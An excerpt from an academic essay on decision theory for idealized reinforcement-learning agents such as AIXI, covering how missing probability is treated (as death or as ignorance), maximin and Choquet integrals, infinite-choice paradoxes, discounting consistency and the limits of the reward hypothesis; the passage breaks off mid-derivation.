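For AIXI's semimeasures, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the core gives:

$$\oint u \, d\nu = \min_{p \,\in\, \mathrm{Core}(\nu)} \int u \, dp$$

An agent that maximizes it therefore follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst admissible expected value is highest. The equality holds because $\nu$ is convex, meaning that $\nu(A \cup B) + \nu(A \cap B) \ge \nu(A) + \nu(B)$ for any two events $A$ and $B$.

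The integral also equals an ordinary expected utility in which each partial history has the utility of its worst possible continuation. If a hypothesis makes predictions about the bridge for only six years, that history gets utility 0, because the bridge might collapse in the seventh. The worst continuation also assumes the worst later actions by the agent, as if the agent lost control of itself when the predictions stopped. This assumption makes no difference when utility depends only on rewards.

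Suppose utility is the discounted sum of rewards, and rewards come from a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, so a partial history is worth exactly its rewards so far, just as if the agent had died. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals AIXI's standard value in this case. Standard AIXI, with rewards between 0 and 1, can therefore be described either as an agent that expects to die or as one that expects to live and assumes the worst.

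The equivalence fails when a designer who believes in endings assigns an early end a higher utility than the worst possible future, or a lower utility than every possible future. No Choquet integral can represent such a utility function.

### The perilous environment again

The two readings differ in the perilous environment, where action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance each time of leaving the agent without any further predictions. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, which excludes 0.

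Always choosing action 1 loses no probability and is worth 1 on any reading. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every later step. The chance that predictions have lasted through step $t$ is $2^{-t}$, in which case the reward is 2, and otherwise the agent counts on 1:

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\left[\,2^{-t} \times 2 + (1 - 2^{-t}) \times 1\,\right] = 1 + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$$

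The Choquet integral gives the same figure. Total utility is certain to reach 1, and it has a guaranteed chance of 1/2 of reaching the levels from 1 to 1.5, 1/4 for the levels from 1.5 to 1.75, and so on. Multiplying the width of each range by its chance and adding the results gives $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \dots = 4/3$. Wyeth and Hutter note only that this is higher than 2/3, but it is also higher than 1, so the agent's preference reverses.

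One can also rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. The reward of 2 then becomes certain after action 2, and always choosing that action is worth 2.

Subtracting 3 from both rewards previously made the agent prefer to risk death. The table shows what happens when the list of possible rewards shifts as well, from 1 and 2 to −2 and −1:

| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Always action 1, after the shift | Always action 2, after the shift |
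|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

With ignorance or rescaling, every value falls by exactly 3, because the agent always expects another reward and each reward has fallen by 3, so the ranking stays the same. The worst-case agent also has no reason to seek its own death, because an action that is certain to stop the predictions has the lowest possible value, even when all rewards are negative. This removes the suicidal behaviour that Martin and colleagues found, along with the safety device they hoped to build on it.

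However, the worst-case value depends on the lowest reward the designer lists as possible, which is arbitrary, like the zero in the death reading. If that reward is $m$, always choosing action 2 is worth $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}m$. The agent prefers action 2 when $m$ is above 1/2 and action 1 when it is below. Adding a reward of 0 to the list, even one the agent never receives, lowers the value from 4/3 to 2/3 and reverses the choice. Adding a penalty of −10 for some unrelated accident lowers it to −6.

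A high minimum reward can also make the agent reckless. Suppose action 2 has a 99 per cent chance of ending the predictions. With rewards of 1 and 2, always choosing action 2 has a worst-case value of about 1.005, slightly better than action 1, because the agent assumes it will receive at least 1 per step whatever happens. If the missing probability is death, the expected reward from always choosing action 2 is about 0.01.

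### Rescaling to one

The usual way to rescale is Solomonoff normalization, which divides each probability by their sum, as in the "safe twin" of a risky environment. An agent that normalizes its beliefs therefore acts as if it could not die. Normalizing is reasonable if a program's failure to print has nothing to do with danger, and disastrous otherwise.

There is also more than one way to rescale. Suppose there are three equally weighted programs: one prints a single 0 and stops, one prints 0 forever, and one prints 1 forever. Solomonoff normalization gives the first digit a 2/3 chance of being 0, because two of the three programs predict it. If we first remove the program that stops and then predict, the chance is 1/2. One might defend 2/3 because the program that stops does predict the first digit, or 1/2 because a program that breaks down is a poor guide from the start. Wyeth and Hutter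 see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, though they leave open that philosophers might find a justified one.

### Which values a program can approximate

Although no program can run AIXI exactly, some of these values are easier to approximate than others. Leike and Hutter (2015) classify them in *On the Computability of AIXI* by how they can be approximated. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that only rise and converge to it, so each estimate is a guaranteed minimum. A quantity is limit computable if the estimates converge to it but may also fall along the way. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest estimate, but with no guarantee of how close it is. Approximating anything harder would require a device that solves the halting problem.

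Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research. AIXI as originally defined is not limit computable, for two reasons. One is that the agent may have to determine whether two actions are exactly equally good, which is harder than determining which is better when they differ. Accepting any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem.

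The other reason is that the original formula for an infinite life counted rewards only in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original formula values the first action at 0 because the history ends, so the agent chooses the 0.01. In the perilous environment, the original formula would value always choosing action 2 at 0, while the newer formula values it at 2/3 because it includes rewards collected before the end. The newer formula also makes a nearly optimal version of AIXI limit computable.

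Wyeth and Hutter prove a stronger result for the worst-case value: it is lower semicomputable whenever the probabilities are lower semicomputable and the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable. The agent can estimate this value by running all the programs in parallel and assuming the worst about everything they have not yet printed. When a program prints another observation, some probability moves from the worst continuation to one that is at least as good, so the estimate can only rise. By contrast, if missing probability means death and rewards can be negative, a new observation may bring a reward of −1 and lower the estimate, so the standard value is generally not lower semicomputable.

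The stronger result has a modest practical benefit. It does not improve the construction of a nearly optimal AIXI, which needs only limit computability, but it can help prove that a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length approaches the ideal. Normalized probabilities are limit computable but not lower semicomputable, because normalization divides one rising estimate by another and the quotient can rise or fall. Removing every program that will ever stop is harder still, and for some universal computers the result is not even limit computable. These results do not settle whether missing probability means death, so a convenient formula can still give an agent the wrong attitude to its own ignorance.

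### Does ignorance justify pessimism?

Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The agent does not need that assumption in the perilous environment with rewards of 1 and 2. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth between 4/3 and 2, so action 2 is better under every distribution in the core. If 0 is also a possible reward, always choosing action 2 is worth between 2/3 and 2, and the choice depends on the agent's attitude to ignorance.

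The best-known defence of maximin starts from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but prefer the urn with the known proportion. No probabilities fit this pattern, because both colours in the unknown urn would need a probability below 1/2. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) explains it by supposing that people consider a set of distributions and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set.

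They derive this rule from axioms, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for expected utility. They weaken independence, so that mixing two options with a third must preserve the preference between them only if the third has the same result in every state of the world. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two options is at least as good as either if the person is indifferent between them. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose a colour gives exactly a one-half chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever it contains. A person's preferences satisfy these axioms, along with more familiar conditions such as completeness and transitivity, if and only if the person maximizes the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions.

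The theorem shows that maximin is coherent, but not that an ignorant agent must be pessimistic, because the uncertainty aversion axiom already assumes pessimism. If that axiom is reversed, so that a mixture of two equally good options is never better than either one, the same reasoning leads to maximizing the highest expected utility. The theorem also derives the set of distributions from the agent's preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that this set can be smaller than the core, so even someone who accepts every axiom needs a further argument for using AIXI's whole core as the set.

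*Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* (2021), a statistics paper, argues more directly that nothing less than full pessimism is justified. Its argument is that if nothing makes one distribution in the set more likely than another, the only way to guarantee a small expected loss is to make the largest expected loss small. This is convincing for someone who needs a guarantee, such as an engineer who must certify that a dam will hold. But the lack of any ranking among the distributions gives no more reason to act on the worst than on the best, and an agent that wants a high reward rather than a guaranteed one may reasonably give up some security.

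The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several less pessimistic rules. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the worst and best values. If an agent gives the best case a weight of $\alpha$, then in the perilous environment with 0 on the list, it assigns always choosing action 2 a value of $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{4}{3}\alpha$. It prefers action 2 when $\alpha$ exceeds 1/4, so even a fairly cautious agent would disagree with maximin. However, AIXI's beliefs don't determine $\alpha$.

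Others reject the demand for a single number. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), the statistician Peter Walley favoured a rule called maximality, which permits any option unless some alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution. Suppose half of a committee ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Maximality permits B because no single alternative ranks above it for every member, but E-admissibility excludes B because no member ranks it first. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare both rules with maximin in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three rules agree with expected utility when the set contains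 only one distribution.

With 0 on the list, maximality and E-admissibility permit both constant policies in the perilous environment. This accurately reflects the agent's ignorance, and it gives up completeness, the axiom with the weakest support. But the agent has to act, so a designer would still need a way to choose between them. Levi's own procedure ends by selecting the option with the best worst outcome, which brings back a form of maximin as a tie-breaker.

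### Learning after the predictions stop

Critics of maximin also object to the choices it produces over time. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives the example of an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on black pays 10 and has an expected value of 10/3. A bet on red also pays 10 but might be worth nothing, so a maximin agent bets on black. Now suppose the agent can pay a fee beforehand to receive 10 if the ball is yellow as well. Black is then worth at least 10/3 and red exactly 20/3, so the agent plans to bet on red. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, the fee is gone and the choice between black and red is the same as if it had never paid. An agent that keeps to its plan still bets on red if it paid and on black if it did not, so it bases its decision on a sunk cost.

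Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people who prefer the known urn are misapplying a sensible habit. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may have manipulated the odds, so it is wise to expect the worst, but nobody has manipulated the urn in the laboratory. Nor has anyone manipulated AIXI's missing probability, which comes from programs that fail to print and does not tend to favour the worst continuation.

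The sunk-cost objection does not apply to Wyeth and Hutter's agent. Its worst-case value is also an ordinary expected utility over histories that may break off, so a plan that is best at the start remains best later, except in histories with probability 0. This consistency comes from how the agent updates its beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with ignorance.

The standard way to update a credal set is to update each member separately. In the example with the digits, the probability that the second digit is 1 lies between 1/4 and 3/4 before any digit appears. After the first digit, whichever it is, the range widens to between 1/6 and 5/6, because some members had assigned the whole missing half to sequences that begin with that digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this effect dilation. A maximin agent that holds a bet on the second digit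 would pay to avoid seeing the first. After ten digits, the agent still knows almost nothing about the next one. The range runs from about 0.0005 to 0.9995, because the set always contains members that predicted all ten digits correctly and give the eleventh a probability near 0 or 1 of being 1.

Walley accepted a similar result for complete ignorance, where the range starts at 0 to 1 and no evidence can narrow it. He regarded such beliefs as trivial and recommended starting with slightly more definite ones. This does not help here, because half of the agent's probability was definite from the start.

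Wyeth and Hutter's agent updates differently. When an observation arrives, it drops the probability that was missing before that observation. In the example, it then gives the second digit a one-half chance of being 1, and it can keep learning. But this treats a program that stopped printing as if the new observation had refuted it, which is right only if the program predicted that the sequence would end, not if it made no prediction. The agent also values a bet on the second digit at 1/4 before the first digit appears and at 1/2 afterwards, whatever the first digit is. If a first digit is bound to come, the agent can foresee this rise and has no good reason to value the bet at only 1/4 now. The lower value makes sense if the missing half is a real chance that no digit will ever come.

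## A reward that always grows if the agent waits

Wyeth and Hutter guarantee a best policy for AIXI with general utilities only if the utility function is continuous. To show what can go wrong otherwise, they describe a button that the agent may press once. Pressing it at step $t$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$, and nothing else gives any reward. The interaction never ends, and a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

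Pressing the button gives a reward of 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.999 at step 1,000. The agent can always get more by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it never presses. Choosing the step at random doesn't help, because the expected reward is still below 1 and pressing at some fixed step gives more. So no policy is optimal, even though the agent knows exactly how the button works.

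The agent's preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The axioms let it compare any two policies, but they don't guarantee that one policy is at least as good as all the others. When no such policy exists, the agent can't follow the rule "choose the option with the highest expected utility".

A fixed lifetime of $m$ steps would solve the problem, because the agent should then press at step $m$. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses the same example to show that this solution fails for an immortal agent. As $m$ grows, the agent should wait longer before pressing, and in the limit it never presses.

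### What the discount factor decides

With a discount factor $\gamma$, pressing at step $t$ is worth $\gamma^{t-1}(1 - 1/t)$ at the start. Waiting from step $t$ to step $t+1$ is an improvement if

$$\gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{t+1}\right) > 1 - \frac{1}{t}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad t^2 < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ the right-hand side is 10. Waiting is worthwhile at step 3 but not at step 4, so the agent presses at step 4 and receives a reward of 0.75. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the right-hand side is 100, and steps 10 and 11 tie, each with a discounted value of about 0.822. For $\gamma = 0.9999$ steps 100 and 101 tie. The best step grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the discounted answers don't converge to a solution of the original problem.

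A discount factor is easy to defend if it describes a real risk. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions the common justification that the agent has a probability $1-\gamma$ of dying at each step. If the button has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step, an agent that doesn't discount should press at step 10 or 11. But if the button never breaks, a factor of 0.99 has no such basis, and whoever sets it is deciding when the agent presses.

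### Continuity and the goals it excludes

A utility function is continuous if, for every infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among the histories that share its first $n$ steps both approach that history's utility as $n$ grows. The undiscounted button's utility function is not continuous at the history in which the agent never presses. That history has utility 0, but however long the agent has waited, it can still get almost 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards after step $n$ can add at most $0.9^n$, so this gap shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows.

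Continuity guarantees a best policy when the agent has finitely many actions and observations. There is an infinite list of policies whose values approach the upper limit. Infinitely many of them share a first action. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do after each possible first observation, and so on for later steps. These shared choices define a new policy, and for any number of steps, some policy on the list agrees with it for at least that long. By continuity, the values of these matching policies approach the new policy's value, so the new policy reaches the upper limit. For the undiscounted button, the same construction turns "press at step 2", "press at step 3" and so on into "never press", whose value is 0 rather than the upper limit of 1.

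Lattimore and Hutter use this argument for rewards. They require the expected discounted future reward to approach zero under every policy, which always happens if the discount weights have a finite sum. For other weights, this condition is too weak, because the future reward has to shrink at a common rate for all policies. The undiscounted button satisfies the weaker condition, since nothing remains to be collected after a press and an agent that never presses never collects anything.

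*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* includes a similar requirement as an axiom called horizon continuity. If an agent follows one policy for $n$ steps and then switches to another, the value must approach the value of never switching as $n$ grows. The paper describes this as a mild form of impatience, which keeps near-future events from becoming meaningless next to an infinite future. The discount factor can exceed 1 in some situations, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

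Continuity is sufficient for a best policy to exist, but it is stricter than necessary because it excludes goals that no finite stretch of history can settle. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a player who says "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize for saying "1" infinitely often. Every finite beginning can still lead to a win or a loss, so the utility function isn't continuous, yet saying "1" every time is clearly a best policy. The goal of keeping a dam standing forever also violates continuity, since a dam that has stood for $n$ years may fail in the next, but it too has a best policy. Utility jumps up in the limit, from dams that fail ever later to one that never fails. Only a jump down, as with the button, can leave the agent without a best policy.

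### Wine, apples and successors

Philosophers have discussed puzzles like the button since at least 1983, when John Pollock asked when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). If the wine's quality approaches a ceiling, the problem is the same as the button. If its quality has no ceiling, discounting may not determine when to drink it. A discount factor of 0.9 per year gives an answer for a wine that gains one unit of quality each year, but not for one that doubles in quality each year, because each year of waiting then multiplies the discounted value by 1.8.

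In Satan's Apple, a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the $n$th piece a value of $1/2^n$ and expulsion a value of $-10$. Taking any given piece makes Eve better off whatever she does with the others, because one piece never changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many. But if she takes them all, she ends up with $1 - 10 = -9$, which is worse than the 0 she would get by refusing them all.

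Arntzenius and colleagues consider the case where Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once, and reject the step from "each piece is better taken" to "take every piece". That step is valid for finitely many choices. For example, if green trousers improve every outfit and there are finitely many outfits, one outfit is best, and it must include the green trousers. With infinitely many outfits there may be no best one, so the argument fails.

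If Satan offers the pieces one at a time, what Eve should do depends on what she believes about her later choices. If she thinks taking the first piece will lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it will lead her to refuse them, she should refuse. But if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, the paper concludes that she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this conclusion easier to accept, the paper describes a case in which each piece has its own adviser, and all the advisers decide at the same time in separate cubicles. Each adviser who cares only about Eve should recommend taking their piece.

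The undiscounted button poses a worse problem for an agent that decides afresh at each step and correctly foresees its later decisions. From step 2 on, such an agent should press exactly when it would not press at any later step. Suppose it would press at some step, say step 5. Then it would not press at step 6 or later. But at step 6 it would have no later press to wait for, so it should press, which is a contradiction. If it would never press, it should press at step 2. So no series of decisions is rational at every step. Bacon (2011), in *A paradox for supertask decision makers*, constructs other infinite sequences in which an agent can respond rationally to any single choice but not to all of them.

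*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the common pattern, in which a sequence of improving choices converges to a choice far worse than the sequence would suggest. It shows that agents facing such a sequence can be money-pumped even though their preferences have no obvious defect. Suppose the agent plans to press the button at step 2 and pays half of the gain each time someone offers to postpone the plan by a step. If all the offers arrive before step 2, at ever shorter intervals, the fees add up to 0.25 and the agent never presses. It gives up a plan worth 0.5 and ends with −0.25. Unlike the agent in the usual money pump, it never prefers an earlier plan to a later one.

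The procrastination paradox looks similar but has a different cause. It comes from agent foundations, the study of idealized reasoners, and concerns an endless line of agents who want a button to be pressed at some time. They don't care who presses it, so each agent presses only if it is not certain that a later one will. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the agents consult an oracle that gives consistent probabilities for what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. If an agent were not certain that it or a successor would press the button, it could not be certain that a successor would, so it would press the button itself, contradicting its uncertainty. Every agent must therefore be certain that the button will be pressed, but this is consistent with nobody pressing it. Good policies are easy to find here, and the problem is that the agents trust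 their successors. A deadline removes the problem, because the last agent has no successor to rely on.

### Binding, settling for enough, or no answer

One proposed answer is for the agent to bind itself. Eve could commit to taking only the first million pieces, and she would remain in the Garden. But she could equally commit to a million and one, which is better. Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge that binding leaves her to choose from an endless list of improving plans, with no best plan. The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. If Eve had an independent chance of one in ten million of accepting each later piece by accident, she would almost certainly accept infinitely many.

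They do not consider an agent irrational for being unable to bind itself, and they conclude that perfectly rational agents sometimes do worse for lacking this ability. Meacham objects to using this as a general excuse for a decision theory. He compares it to an earlier excuse that relied on mixed acts, in which an agent leaves its choice to chance, and argues that both fail for similar reasons. The excuse also does not help Eve, who needs advice for the situation she is in. The theory leads her to an outcome that it ranks below refusing everything.

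Willpower doesn't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory either. Meacham points out that such an agent can't carry out a plan that the theory requires it to abandon. Binding helps only if it gives the agent a new option at the start, such as a timer that presses the button automatically.

The agent could also settle for a policy that is good enough. Meacham suggests permitting any option whose expected utility is within a tiny margin of the upper limit. With a margin of 0.001, the agent may press the button at step 1,000 or any later step, but it may not wait forever. The margin is arbitrary, like the discount factor, but it directly limits how much the agent can lose. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives up about a tenth of the available reward, and it would need a factor of 0.999999 to keep the loss to 0.001. If utility has no upper limit, Meacham permits any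 option above some very large amount, which is harder to justify because the agent can always gain that much again.

Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that most real planning problems have no best plan. An office robot deciding which of two offices to deliver a document to can improve the worse plan by adding a trip to recharge its battery, then improve the other plan in the same way. He therefore recommends adopting a new plan if it improves the whole set of plans the agent already has. This is sensible for a robot that has to start work, but it doesn't solve the button problem without a limit on replanning, because an agent that keeps looking for improvements will replace "press at step 2" with "press at step 3", and so on, without ever pressing the button.

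The remaining answer is that rationality doesn't always determine what we should do. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this when there is no best option and utility has no upper limit. They would only rank the choices, putting a request for two years of life above a request for one. For the button, this ranking correctly places every press after step 1 above never pressing. A designer can't use it to choose a particular step to program, but any late step avoids the serious mistake, and a stated margin is a reasonable way to choose one.

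### Averages and overtaking

One could also avoid discounting by using the average-reward criterion, which ranks endless streams of rewards by their average over the first $m$ steps as $m$ goes to infinity. This makes every policy for the button optimal, including never pressing it, because a single reward of at most 1 adds nothing to the average in the limit. The criterion also gives the same value to a reward of 1 at every step as to a million steps of 0 followed by 1 forever.

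Some streams have no long-run average. In Hutter's example, the agent receives one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the criterion can't compare this stream with a constant reward of 1/2.

The overtaking criterion ranks one reward stream above another if, from some step on, the first stream's running total stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. It correctly ranks 1s forever above a million 0s followed by 1s forever. It also ranks pressing the button at any step after the first above never pressing, but it ranks pressing at each step below pressing at the next, so there is still no best policy.

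Overtaking can't rank the repeating stream 1, 0, 0, 1 against the repeating stream 0, 1, 1, 0, because the lead in total reward keeps changing. It also requires extreme patience, since it ranks a billion steps of 0 followed by 1.001 forever above a constant 1, although the first stream's total takes about a trillion steps to catch up. This ranking is defensible for an agent certain to last forever, but absurd for any machine that might break down.

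### Discounting without changing plans

Discounting can create its own problem if the agent's weights change over time. Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but after 30 days they choose the 100 dollars. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this pattern. If a delay of $n$ days divides a reward by $1+n$, the 110 dollars are at first worth about 3.4 and the 100 dollars about 3.2, but 30 days later they are worth 55 and 100.

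Lattimore and Hutter determine exactly which discount weights avoid such reversals. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent, at step $k$, gives to a reward at step $t$. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k \, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

In other words, the relative weights of any two future rewards must never change. Suppose an agent at first gives equal weight to rewards at steps 10 and 11, but once it reaches step 10, it gives the immediate reward twice the weight of the later one. If it can choose between a reward of 0.6 at step 10 and a reward of 0.9 at step 11, it will plan to wait for the 0.9 but take the 0.6 when it reaches step 10.

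If weights depend only on the length of the delay, only a constant discount factor satisfies the condition, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. But weights can also depend on the date. A weight of $1/t^2$ for every reward at step $t$ is consistent, and Hutter recommends it because the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Such an agent presses our button at step 2. If it meets a new button after 100 steps, with payments that start again from 0, it waits until its eighth step with that button to press it.

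An agent that gives every reward a weight of 1 is consistent, but it may have no best policy. An agent can also have a best plan at each step but never carry one out. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that cares only about rewards at the current step and the next one. Pressing a button gives it a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. At each step, its best plan is to wait and press the button at the next step, so it never presses it.

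If the agent knows that its weights will change, it can treat its future selves as other players in a game and look for a policy from which no single self would gain by deviating. Exactly two policies for this button meet that condition, pressing at odd steps and pressing at even steps. The agent at step 1 prefers to press at even steps, so it waits once and receives 2/3. But such games can have several solutions with different values, which Lattimore and Hutter take as another reason to use consistent weights. They also prove that the loss from inconsistency is limited by the total change in the weights, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a discount factor, do little harm.

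*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compared two learning programs on 50 Atari games. Both received the current time step, but one had consistent weights and the other's weights changed as it played. The consistent program scored higher in 33 games. This suggests that consistency helps in practice, though each result was an average over only three training runs.

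## Goals that a reward at every step cannot express

A discount factor determines how much each reward counts, but someone first has to express the goal as rewards. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, conjectured that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum of the numerical rewards an agent receives. If this reward hypothesis is true, a theory of reward maximization applies to every goal an agent could have.

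Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They represent a goal as preferences between lotteries over finite histories. An agent prefers one policy to another if, from some step on, it always prefers the histories that the first policy has produced so far. Each step $t$, consisting of an observation and an action, has a reward $r(t)$ and its own discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of everything that follows. A discount that is always 1 gives a plain sum of rewards, while a discount of 0 makes the rest of the history irrelevant, as if the task had ended. They prove that rewards and discounts can express the agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference.

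### The fifth axiom

Write $t \cdot A$ for the history $A$ with the step $t$ added in front, where $A$ can also be a lottery over histories. The axiom requires that each step $t$ has a number $\gamma(t)$ such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$u(t \cdot A) + \gamma(t)\,u(B) = u(t \cdot B) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

The equation means that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries. Suppose $\gamma(t) = 1$ and a fair coin will send a traveller either to the beach or to the office. An hour of traffic, the transition $t$, will come before one of the two, and the axiom requires the traveller not to care which. In general, the history that begins with $t$ has probability $1/(1+\gamma(t))$ in each lottery and the other history has the rest, so the odds are even only when $\gamma(t) = 1$.

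Rearranging the equation shows what it rules out:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

A step can shrink all the differences in value between possible futures by the same factor, or erase them, but it can never reverse them. What has already happened therefore cannot make the worse of two futures the better one.

To find the rewards, let $B$ be the empty history, which has utility 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the step $t$ alone. The equation becomes $u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$. Applying this to each later step in turn gives the utility of a whole history as the sum $r_1 + \gamma_1 r_2 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 r_3 + \dots$. Conversely, every utility of this form satisfies the axiom, because $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A)$ is then the same for every $A$.

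### At least one apple, exactly one apple

Suppose a robot works in an orchard and at each step either picks an apple or doesn't. If its goal is to pick at least one apple, a history has utility 1 if it contains an apple and 0 otherwise. A step without an apple has reward 0 and discount 1, because the utility then depends only on the rest of the history. A step with an apple has reward 1 and discount 0, because the goal is achieved whatever happens later. If the robot picks apples at the third and fifth steps, the third adds 1 to the total and the fifth adds 0. The total is 1, which matches the history's utility, and the goal passes the test.

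Now suppose the goal is to pick exactly one apple. Let $t$ be a step with an apple, let $A$ be a history without apples and let $B$ be a history with one. On their own, $A$ has utility 0 and $B$ has utility 1. After an apple, these values swap, because $t \cdot A$ contains one apple and $t \cdot B$ contains two. The axiom then requires

$$1 + \gamma(t) \times 1 = 0 + \gamma(t) \times 0$$

so the discount would have to be −1, which the theorem does not allow. Allowing negative discounts would not help either. If $B$ contains two apples instead of one, both $A$ and $B$ have utility 0 on their own, but $t \cdot A$ still has utility 1 and $t \cdot B$ has utility 0. The equation becomes $1 = 0$ for every discount.

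This goal is ordinary. A nurse who has to give a patient exactly one dose of a drug has the same goal. The goal also satisfies the four standard axioms, since it assigns a utility to every history.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier proposed a simpler condition, the memoryless axiom, under which an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when it prefers $t \cdot A$ to $t \cdot B$. The two axioms are equivalent for discounts above 0. The goal of picking at least one apple violates the memoryless axiom, because after the first apple the robot no longer cares about picking another. The fifth axiom is more permissive because it allows a discount of 0.

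### Adding a memory

Rewards can express the goal of picking exactly one apple if the robot can observe how many apples it has picked so far. The first and second pickings are then different steps, so they can have different rewards. Picking an apple when the count is 0 gets a reward of 1, picking one when the count is 1 gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. With a discount of 1, the total is 1 for a history with exactly one apple and 0 for any other.

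Bowling and colleagues make this repair by letting the designer observe more than the agent does. The designer can then send the right rewards even if the robot never sees the count. But the robot would see the same action sometimes bring 1 and sometimes −1, so it would still have to keep count itself to act well.

The memory triples the number of states, because the robot has to distinguish three counts (0, 1, and 2 or more). If the goal is to pick exactly one of each of ten kinds of fruit, the number of states grows by a factor of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, and the robot has to learn what to do in each of them unless it can generalize. If the goal is to pick as many apples as pears, the memory has to store a difference that can grow without limit. The designer also has to know in advance what the goal depends on.

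Storing the entire history would always work. But in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) doubt that an agent could learn from rewards that depend on everything so far, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. If ten steps are possible at each point, there are $10^{20}$ histories of length 20. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Silviu Pitis saves memory by merging histories after which the agent ranks all policies the same way, but notes that this may still leave uncountably many states when the environment has only finitely many.

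*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) identifies the smallest memory that suffices for tasks of fixed length. The construction merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever common plan follows, and both conditions still hold after any further step the two share. In the orchard, the agent needs to remember only the three counts. The result assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and fully known, but a designer who is still trying to write down a goal rarely knows that much.

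### When the goal is a way of behaving

A designer may also care about how an agent behaves in general. Abel and colleagues study such tasks in environments with finitely many states, where the reward can depend only on the current step. The designer can specify a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events of a fixed length. They prove that each form includes tasks that no such reward can express. One example is the task of always moving a robot in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

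A smaller example shows why. An environment has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose the actions do not affect which state comes next. The value of a policy is then a contribution from its action in the first state plus a contribution from its action in the second. Write $V_{12}$ for the value of using action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and similarly for the other policies. Whatever the rewards are,

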